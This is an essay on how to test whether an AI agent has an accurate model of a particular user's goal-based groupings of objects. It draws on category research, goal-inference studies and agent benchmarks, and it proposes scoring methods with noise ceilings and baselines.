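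A story leaves out the name of the category, as Barsalou's story about Roy and the Mafia did. Market researchers have worked out a careful way to write such stories. In Srivastava, Leone and Shocker (1981), *Market Structure Analysis*, 260 people read about 24 situations in which someone has to pay for something, and said which of 24 financial services they would consider using. In one situation, a car breaks down on a trip out of town, and the driver has to pay a small garage about $100 immediately to continue.

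Each story included the same six kinds of information, such as how much money the person needed, whether they were away from home and how soon they had to pay. The researchers chose 24 of the 144 possible combinations so that they could estimate the effect of each kind separately. A test of a user model could do the same for Joan's trip by varying the weather, the length of the journey and whether she has to carry her own bags. If the raincoat matters to her only when the forecast is bad, the agent should predict that.

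The task is much harder when the agent has to infer the goal. For example, Joan asks her neighbour to take the dog, looks up trains to Inverness, and then tells her assistant to get her things together. The assistant has to work out that she is going away before it can decide what to pack.

In *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) built a system, Tempo, that infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer. When the first author tried it, Tempo grouped watching classical music, ordering food, looking at health-monitoring services and following election news as ways of managing homesickness. These activities have little in common apart from the goal. But the evidence often fits several goals. Someone who looks into moving to a new city and messages their partner about schools may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to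 leave a place where they no longer feel they belong.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated the goals it inferred. They rated 80% of these goals positively for accuracy, but they also rated 79% of the goals positively when they came from a much simpler version without Tempo's step-by-step analysis or the users' descriptions of themselves. People may find it easy to agree with a plausible description of their goals. Predicting which objects they would choose is a stricter test because the agent can't pass just by sounding plausible.

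### Why inferring a goal is a separate ability

An agent that struggles to work out the user's goal might fall back on the goal it would choose itself. Some evidence suggests that this would often be wrong. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions as a goal and tried to find the right ingredients. Two-ingredient potions were easier than four-ingredient ones, and nobody earned anything extra for learning a recipe.

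People spread their choices quite evenly over the six potions, although they differed a good deal from one another. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B chose easy potions and repeated their choices more often than people did. GPT-5 and Qwen brewed the potions they chose more successfully than people, but did worse in a surprise test on all the recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more like people in how often it chose easy potions and repeated a choice, but it still spread its choices less evenly. Neither telling models to act like the human participants nor having them reason step by step made much difference.

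The models also varied little from one run to the next. This is a particular concern for a user model, because one that tends towards the same few goals for every user will suit some users much better than others.

However, the models in this study chose their own goals and didn't have to work out someone else's. A model could choose potions quite differently from a person and still be good at telling that Joan is planning a trip. The study does show that skill at reaching goals doesn't guarantee human-like choices of which goals to pursue. A good score when the researchers name the goal is therefore weak evidence that an agent could have identified it, so the test should report results separately for each way of supplying the goal.

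### Changing the goal partway through

Goals can also change mid-task. Joan may be packing for Inverness when the smoke alarm goes off. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested whether customer-service agents could follow such changes. Each of its 315 tasks gave a simulated customer a list of goals, such as checking transactions and then disputing one. The customer moved to the next goal after a few turns or once the agent had been helpful. The agent never saw the list, though the customer often made the change explicit.

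The researchers counted how many turns the agent took to acknowledge the new goal, to use a relevant tool and to achieve the goal. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the goal changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%, though these models are now old. "Recovered" meant only that the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't pass the customer to a human. An agent can evidently notice a change without responding to it correctly, since Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but had a higher overall success score on the same tasks, 69.9% against 59.5%.

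A test of a user model should therefore check the groupings themselves. Before the fire alarm goes off, the agent should expect Joan to group the tablets with the novel, and afterwards with the photo album. The tablets should stay on the list throughout, since she needs them in both cases, but an agent that rebuilds the list from scratch may drop them. In a harder version, Joan would only mention that she can smell burning, without announcing the change.

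### Which goals to include

A test of a user model needs to cover only a fair sample of that user's goals, since people can have any number of goals and no test could include them all. Barsalou limited his 1983 conclusions in a similar way. He wrote that it would probably be impossible to list all ad hoc categories, and he drew conclusions only about the few he had studied.

Market researchers have a procedure for finding such goals. As Day and colleagues describe it, people start with a few products and list as many uses for them as they can. They then add other products that suit those uses, and other uses for the new products. A second group judges whether each product suits each use. One study of this kind covered 52 medicines and 52 situations, such as having a stuffy nose. That makes 2,704 judgments, though each person needn't make all of them.

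Joan could do the first part on her own. Her raincoat might remind her of walking the dog in the evening, which might remind her of a torch, and the torch of a power cut. The advantage is that the goals come from her and not from the researchers. When Srivastava and colleagues collected uses for financial services in this way, customers distinguished between paying in a shop that offers credit and paying elsewhere. The bank's managers hadn't identified this distinction at first, but it turned out to be one of the three that mattered most.

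Records of what Joan does would add goals she doesn't think to mention, but they have gaps too. The goals Tempo inferred over-represented work, probably because people used their computers more for work than for private life. Rare but serious events, such as a house fire, are unlikely to appear in anyone's records, so the researchers would have to add the goals for those themselves.

The sample also shouldn't contain too many goals of one type. Day and colleagues recommend grouping the situations first, because a surplus of similar ones distorts the results. A simple way to do this for Joan is to measure how far the objects for two goals overlap:

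$$\text{overlap}(g,h)=\frac{\text{number of objects that serve both } g \text{ and } h}{\text{number of objects that serve } g \text{ or } h}$$

The fire and the trip share only one of eight objects, the tablets, so their overlap is 0.125. If Joan would take the raincoat, tablets and toothbrush on a camping weekend, the overlap between that weekend and the week's trip is three out of four, or 0.75, and the two trips belong in the same group.

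The researchers should then hold out whole groups of goals, so the agent sees none of Joan's answers for them before the test. If they held out only the camping weekend, the agent could do well by copying her list for the week's trip. Holding out the fire is a much better test of whether the agent has learned something general about her, such as that she cares more about keepsakes than about expensive things.

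This may be too hard for any agent. Nobody has yet shown that people's criteria carry over from one goal to another, and if Joan's don't, her answers about the garage sale won't help an agent predict what she would save from a fire. Having a friend of hers try the same predictions would help. If the friend does well using general knowledge of Joan, there is something for an agent to learn, even if not from her other answers.

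It is also unclear how many goals are enough. Day and colleagues found no sound basis for deciding how many situations to include or how specific to make them. Joan could keep adding goals until most new ones fall into groups she already has, but a goal she has never mentioned could still bring together things that no earlier goal had.

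## Scoring the test and ruling out other explanations

Suppose an agent correctly predicts 70% of Joan's answers when she has a goal in mind. It may have an accurate model of Joan, or only of what most people would do in a fire. It may even be grouping objects by kind, which produces correct answers on the control triplets because the goal makes no difference there. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparison scores. The main ones here, goal sensitivity and user-specific gain, are proposals, though the corrections for noise are standard statistics.

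### What the agent gains from the goal

Goal sensitivity is how far the agent has moved from ignoring the goal towards the best possible score:

$$G=\frac{m-b}{c-b}$$

Here $m$ is the agent's accuracy on questions with a goal and $c$ is the noise ceiling. The baseline $b$ is the accuracy of an imaginary agent that always gives the answers Joan would give without a goal, whatever the goal is. With $m=70\%$, $b=40\%$ and $c=85\%$, goal sensitivity is 30/45, or 0.67. The imaginary agent scores 0, and random guessing scores about −0.15.

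The baseline depends on the mix of questions. If the test has 100 triplets and the goal changes Joan's answer to 60 of them, the imaginary agent gets only the 40 controls right, so the baseline is 40%. Researchers should measure every agent against this baseline. If they used each agent's own goal-free answers instead, an agent with a poor grasp of ordinary similarity might have a baseline of 25%, and its goal sensitivity would rise to 0.75 for the same score of 70%.

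Evaluators should also report accuracy on the controls separately. One agent might get 32 of the 60 changed triplets and 38 of the 40 controls right, while another gets 50 and 20. Both have a goal sensitivity of 0.67, but the second agent often regroups things when the goal doesn't call for it.

Some goals hardly change Joan's answers. With a baseline of 80% and a ceiling of 85%, one extra correct answer in 100 would raise goal sensitivity by 0.2, so the score is mostly noise. It's better to leave such goals out.

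### What the agent knows about this user

An agent could have high goal sensitivity and still treat everyone alike. To check for this, researchers compare its predictions for Joan with her own answers, then with the answers of other people who had the same goal. The user-specific gain is the first accuracy minus the second. If these are 70% and 66%, the gain is 4 points, which means the agent predicts what the goal requires but captures little that is specific to Joan.

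The agent's gain is the percentage of Joan's answers it matches minus the percentage of another person's answers that the same predictions match. How much a small gain means depends on how often the two people differ. When they give the same answer, the agent is right about both or wrong about both, so the gain comes entirely from the questions on which they differ. If they differ on 20 questions out of 100, and the agent matches Joan on 10 of those and the other person on 6, the gain is 4 points. Perfect knowledge of Joan's recorded answers would have given a gain of 20. But if they differed on only five questions, the largest possible gain would be 5 points, and a gain of 4 would be close to the maximum.

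In an experiment on similarity judgments about animals and politicians, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* found that participants repeated their own answers 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only 50% of the time. Those judgments had no stated goal, and people may agree more when given one.

A simple difference in accuracy can mislead if one user is easier to predict than another. Researchers can check by swapping the histories that the agent reads. Here are some made-up results for Ruth, who saves keepsakes, and Tom, who saves necessities:

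| What the agent has read | Accuracy on Ruth's answers | Accuracy on Tom's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's messages | 74% | 60% |
| Tom's messages | 71% | 63% |

The agent scores 14 points higher on Ruth than on Tom after reading Ruth's messages, and still scores 8 points higher on Ruth after reading Tom's. Having the right person's messages adds an average of only 3 points per person, so the agent has learned much less about Ruth than the 14-point gap suggests.

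The comparison group should also resemble Joan in obvious ways. *Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018) describes a study in which Barsalou and Sewell asked people to rate how typical things were from someone else's point of view. People who took the same point of view agreed closely, for instance that vegetarian dinners were typical for hippies and meat dinners were not. People evidently share ideas about how different groups see things, and a language model has probably learned many of these ideas from text. If Joan is a retired teacher and the comparison group is made up of students, an agent could get a large gain just from knowing her age.

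### Scoring a ranking

When Joan ranks the things she would save, the obvious score is the correlation between her ranking and the agent's. Some of that correlation could come from family resemblance, if the agent puts objects first because they resemble the rest of the list. A partial correlation removes this part:

$$r_{au\cdot f}=\frac{r_{au}-r_{af}\,r_{uf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{af}^2)(1-r_{uf}^2)}}$$

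The letters stand for the agent's ranking ($a$), the user's ranking ($u$) and the ranking by family resemblance ($f$). Researchers can calculate $f$ from Joan's goal-free answers. In Barsalou's experiments, family resemblance correlated at .38 with typicality in goal-derived categories before any controls, so let $r_{uf}=.38$.

Suppose two agents' rankings both correlate with Joan's at .30. One agent relies heavily on family resemblance ($r_{af}=.80$), and its partial correlation, controlling for family resemblance, is about zero. The other doesn't use family resemblance at all ($r_{af}=0$), and its partial correlation is .32. Only the second agent has learned something about Joan's order that similarity doesn't provide. If family resemblance is measured noisily, this correction leaves some of its influence in the score.

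### How retesting sets the ceiling

People don't always give the same answer twice, so even an agent that knew Joan perfectly would miss some of her answers. Researchers can estimate the highest score such an agent could get by asking Joan the same questions again. The share of answers she repeats is usually lower than that ceiling, because a slip in either session can cause a mismatch, while the agent only has to predict her answers in one session.

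Suppose that Joan gives her usual answer to each triplet with probability $c$ and otherwise picks one of the other two objects at random. The probability that she gives the same answer in both sessions is

$$a=c^2+\frac{(1-c)^2}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{1+\sqrt{6a-2}}{3}$$

If she repeats 73% of her answers, the ceiling is about 85%, assuming every triplet is equally hard for her. If she is certain about some and guesses at the others, the ceiling can be as low as 73%. An agent with 70% correct and a baseline of 40% has a goal sensitivity of 0.67 under the higher ceiling and about 0.9 under the lower one. A third session would narrow the range.

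The ceiling also depends on which objects are in the test. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, had students say whether items belonged in categories such as furniture and sports, and asked them again three to four weeks later. The students gave the same answer 90% of the time overall, but only about 82% of the time for items in the middle of the typicality scale. If students repeat 82% of their yes-or-no answers on those middle items, the ceiling for those items is between 82% and 90%.

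The ceiling also depends on the time between sessions. *The impact of ChatGPT on human data collection* (Heyman and Heyman, 2023) cites Barsalou's finding that people's typicality ratings correlated with their own earlier ratings at about .92 after an hour, .87 after a day and .80 after one to four weeks. People may partly remember their answers after an hour, which would make the ceiling look too high. A sensible delay is about as long as the time between when the agent last received information about Joan and when she gives the answers it has to predict.

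Each task needs its own ceiling for the agent's score, based on how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability* (Scott, 2003) reports that when people listed members of a category twice, a week apart, the overlap between their lists was only .69. An agent that predicts what Joan will name therefore has a lower ceiling than one that predicts how she will rate a list she can see.

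For correlations, the standard correction is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{uu}\,r_{aa}}$$

where $r_{uu}$ is the correlation between the user's answers in two sessions and $r_{aa}$ is the same for the agent. If Joan's is .80 and the agent always gives the same answer, the highest correlation we can expect is $\sqrt{.80}$, or .89. Agents can be inconsistent as well. When Heyman and Heyman asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for typicality ratings on two occasions a few days apart, the two sets correlated at about .85 on average. With that much noise on the agent's side, a perfect underlying match would show up as a correlation of only .82. Averaging several runs of the agent would remove much of this.

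Using averaged ratings to set the ceiling for an agent's score would be a mistake. *THINGSplus* measured the consistency of its typicality norms by splitting the data randomly in two, correlating the averages of the halves and correcting for their smaller size. This is a reasonable way to check norms, but averages are much more stable than individual people's ratings. In Scott's study, 32 students rated how typical various monsters were. Two students' ratings correlated at .24 on average, while the averages of two halves of the group correlated at .81. An agent could come close to .81 without predicting any one student well.

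Finally, the ceiling has to be calculated from a fresh session. The test keeps only triplets on which Joan has already repeated her answers, so using the same sessions would make the ceiling 100%. That would be too high, because she will have repeated some answers by luck.

### How many questions a stable score needs

An accuracy of 70% on 100 independent questions has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. If we treat the baseline and the ceiling as known, goal sensitivity could range from 0.47 to 0.87. Four times as many questions would halve the margin.

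The user-specific gain is harder to pin down. In the example with a gain of 4 points, the agent was right about Joan alone on 10% of the questions and right about the other person alone on 6%. The number of questions at which the margin of error shrinks to 4 points is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,\big[(0.10+0.06)-0.04^2\big]}{0.04^2}\approx 380$$

With only 100 questions, a gain of 4 points could easily be chance.

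Rankings have the same problem. A partial correlation of .32 based on 20 objects has a 95% interval from about −.16 to .68, so one list of things to save can't show that the agent's ranking reflects Joan's ideal. Researchers would need to combine results for several goals.

These calculations are optimistic because questions about the same objects aren't independent. With 12 objects, each one appears in 55 of the 220 possible triplets, so an agent that doesn't know Joan takes daily tablets can make the same mistake in many of them. Resampling whole objects and whole goals, and recalculating the score each time, gives a better estimate of the uncertainty. Adding objects reduces that uncertainty more than adding triplets from the same 12 objects.

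Joan is unlikely to answer several hundred questions over several sessions. Forty users answering 100 questions each would supply 4,000 answers, enough to show whether the agent's user models work on average, but not how accurate its model of Joan is.

### Whether a preference ranking already captures all this

An agent that helps Joan arguably needs only a ranked list of what she would save in a fire. In ordinary categories, typicality and preference can differ. Scott told participants that they could like a purple red better than a true red and still recognise that it isn't a true red. But in a goal-derived category, the best examples tend to be the most useful members, so ranking things to save in a fire by typicality gives much the same list as ranking them by Joan's preferences. If so, a test of groupings adds nothing to a test of preferences.

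A ranking with a cut-off largely predicts which objects she takes and which she leaves as long as the situation stays the same, but it becomes less reliable when something changes.

Hannah and Pete each own a laptop, an old violin and a winter coat. Hannah cares about what she couldn't replace. Her laptop holds years of work she hasn't backed up, the violin belonged to her grandmother, and the coat is only slightly hard to find in her size. Pete cares about price. His laptop cost $1,500, the violin $800 and the coat $100. Both would save the laptop first, then the violin, then the coat.

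| Situation | Hannah's order | Pete's order |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | laptop, violin, coat | laptop, violin, coat |
| The laptop's files have a backup | violin, coat, laptop | laptop, violin, coat |
| Insurance covers electronics | laptop, violin, coat | violin, coat, laptop |

Once the files are safe, only Hannah drops the laptop. Two agents that had learned only the original rankings would have identical models of Hannah and Pete, so they couldn't predict this difference.

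A richer preference model could. It would have to give each object a value based on its features in the current situation $s$:

$$V(o\mid s)=\sum_k w_k\,x_k(o,s)$$

This is the weighted sum from the fire example, but now the facts change the features while the weights stay the same. Hannah gives irreplaceable things a large weight, and the backup makes the laptop replaceable. To predict her new order, the model must have learned her weights and must account for the backup, what a backup does, and whether Hannah trusts it, since she may still want the laptop if she doesn't.

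A preference model could also store a separate ranking for every situation. Ten true-or-false facts make 1,024 situations, and the agent would need evidence about the ranking in each. Such a model can match any set of answers it has already seen, so researchers should test it on changes it hasn't seen.

The scoring also needs care. The table contains six questions about whether the laptop comes first. An agent that never changes its ranking gets four of them right, and so does an agent that drops the laptop whenever anything changes. Both agents score zero if a user counts as correct only when the agent gets all three situations right for that user.

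Two people may choose to take the same things but construe them differently. Suppose Hannah and Pete would each save a laptop, a box of letters and a gold watch from a fire, and there is room for everything. If they were asked which item is the odd one out in that situation, Hannah would probably pick the watch, because she could replace it, and Pete would probably pick the letters, because nobody would buy them. A model with the right features and weights can predict these answers if it also has a rule for turning them into similarities, but a ranking of the items alone isn't enough.

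The test can therefore distinguish an agent that has memorised an order from one that can use the reasons behind it. But a preference model rich enough to include those reasons makes the same predictions as a model of Hannah's construal, so the test can't distinguish these two models, which for this purpose differ mostly in name.

### Whether the goal's name gives the answer away

"Things to take from a burning house" is a poor choice for a hidden test category because it is the standard example in this field. Scott's paper, like many others, lists the usual answers: money, children, jewellery, photo albums and pets. A language model trained on such texts could get many questions right by recalling which words go with "burning house".

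People also use associations like these. Banks, Wingfield and Connell (2021) asked participants to name members of categories aloud. How closely words were linked in a large collection of text helped predict which members people named and in what order, even after accounting for similarity in how people perceive and act on the things themselves. *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions* interprets its results as evidence that people making quick category decisions both retrieve associations and judge similarity. So using associations isn't a fault in an agent, but the agent might not know anything more.

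One remedy is to pick the answers using only how strongly each object's name is linked to the goal's name in text, and to use the resulting accuracy as the baseline. If that baseline is 60%, the agent that scored 70% has a goal sensitivity of 10/25, or 0.40, instead of 0.67.

A second check compares the agent's accuracy when the test names the goal with its accuracy when a story implies the goal. If accuracy drops sharply when "things to save from a fire" is replaced by a paragraph about smoke under the kitchen door, the agent was probably relying on the phrase. This isn't conclusive, since the agent may have failed to work out from the story that there was a fire.

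The user-specific gain is better at ruling out common associations as an explanation, because the association between "fire" and "photo album" is the same for every user. The most useful objects are those for which the usual answer is wrong. If Joan would leave her album behind because she has scanned it, or go back for a blanket because her grandmother made it, common associations would give the wrong prediction.

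But an agent can also form shallow associations about Joan. If she often mentions her letters, the agent may put them at the top of every list, including the list of things to sell at a garage sale. Ranking her belongings by how often they come up in her messages would be another useful baseline.

### Whether people's judgments are stable enough to be a standard

In 1987, Barsalou argued that stable concepts in long-term memory are an "analytic fiction". Two people's typicality ratings correlated at only .30 to .60, and the same person's ratings changed over time and with the point of view they took. If Joan builds her categories anew each time, there may be no stable grouping for the agent to learn.

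Scott's paper is a direct reply. It points out that most of the changes within one person involved moderately typical items, where people have a lot of room on a rating scale, and that people were more consistent when they ranked the items instead. It also suggests that someone who rates birds from a Chinese point of view is using a separate ad hoc concept, "birds from a Chinese point of view", rather than changing their concept of a bird.

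Scott then ran an experiment in which 31 students rated 200 items one at a time, in random order, so that neighbouring items gave few hints about what each category meant. Their average ratings correlated at .90 to .95 with those of students who rated whole lists, and at .81 to .97 with ratings Rosch published in 1975. This is good evidence that average ratings are stable, but weak evidence that one user's ratings are, because no student rated the items twice.

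*Concepts* (2010) takes a middle position, in which concepts have a stable core that adapts to the context. The test doesn't depend on which position is right, because it specifies the context and requires Joan to answer consistently only within that context.

There is some evidence that a context makes people more consistent. Dieciuc and Folstein report an experiment by Yeh and Barsalou in which people rated typicality twice, two weeks apart:

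| Correlation between ratings | Without a context | With a context |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, two weeks apart | .81 | .88 |
| Two different people | .45 | .70 |
| Difference | .36 | .18 |

The higher correlation in the top row helps the test because it raises the ceiling. The bottom row is less encouraging. The context made each person's ratings more consistent, but it made different people's ratings much more alike, and the personal part of their ratings shrank. If goals have the same effect, a test that includes them will have less noise but also less room for a user-specific gain.

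Hampton and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect from giving people a reason for classifying things. Three groups of 20 students sorted 192 items into eight everyday categories. One group read that the classification had a technical purpose, such as applying tax rules to furniture, another read about a practical purpose, such as helping shop staff find stock, and the third was given no purpose. Students disagreed with the majority on 18.6% of items when given no purpose, and on 17.1% and 18.0% in the two groups given one, a difference well within chance. Having a purpose didn't make individual students more consistent either.

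In a follow-up, students had to explain the scenario aloud before they began, so they can't have skipped it. They seemed to understand it well, but then said they would go by the item's characteristics and their "gut feeling".

The main exception was the department store. Students who were helping its staff were less likely to count a dishwasher or a piano as furniture than expected from its typicality, apparently because they pictured where a shop would put it. The store scenario also reduced disagreement about tools from 21% to 17%. Hampton and colleagues think the familiar situation mattered more than the purpose.

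The students were deciding whether items belonged in established categories such as furniture, and nobody asked them what they would carry out of a fire, so the study doesn't show that goals have no effect on how people group things. But it is a reason to be careful about how a test presents a goal. The instruction "Classify these for insurance purposes" may not change Joan's groupings, while a description of her own hallway filling with smoke probably will.

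The noise ceiling accounts for random inconsistency but not for changes of mind that have a cause. If Joan backs up her laptop between the two sessions, her answers will change because of the backup, and the researchers will mistake the change for noise. They should ask her what has happened since the first session.

### What a correct prediction is evidence of

An agent that predicts all of Hannah's and Pete's answers, including those about the backup and the insurance, clearly has the relevant information and can use it. But it may reread Hannah's messages for every question and work out what she would do with each object separately, without storing anything like her category of irreplaceable things.

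Evidence about the agent's internal representation has to come from its internal activity. Researchers could look for a pattern in that activity that distinguishes the things Hannah can't replace, and then alter that pattern. If the predictions for all of those things shift together and the other predictions don't change, the agent is probably using one shared representation. Finding the pattern without altering it would be weaker evidence, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use for the task.

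Asking the agent to explain itself is not a good substitute, and people's own explanations have a similar weakness. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi had people rate how typical examples were of a category and how important features were to it. Both sets of ratings were more consistent within a person than between people. Yet across five samples, people who gave similar typicality ratings did not tend to give similar feature ratings, so someone can agree with Hannah about every object but for different reasons.

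That is a reason to test the agent with changes such as the backup rather than by comparing its explanation with Joan's. It is also a reason for caution about the laptop example, which assumes that Hannah knows her own criterion. If she says she cares about the files but keeps saving the laptop after backing them up, the agent should predict that choice.

Even her choices in the test only describe what she would do in an imagined fire. In a real fire, she might have half a minute and take whatever is by the door, or nothing. Fire services tell people to leave their belongings behind, so even an agent that predicted her ranking perfectly should urge her to get out. Her considered answers are a better guide to decisions she makes beforehand, such as what to keep in a fireproof box.

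For ordinary goals, researchers can compare what Joan says with what she does. They can ask what she would pack for Inverness and check her suitcase when she leaves, or ask what she would sell and check the table at the garage sale. If she packs most of what she said she would, her stated groupings are a reasonable standard for packing. They may be less reliable for a fire, where she can't go back to the bedroom for something she forgot.
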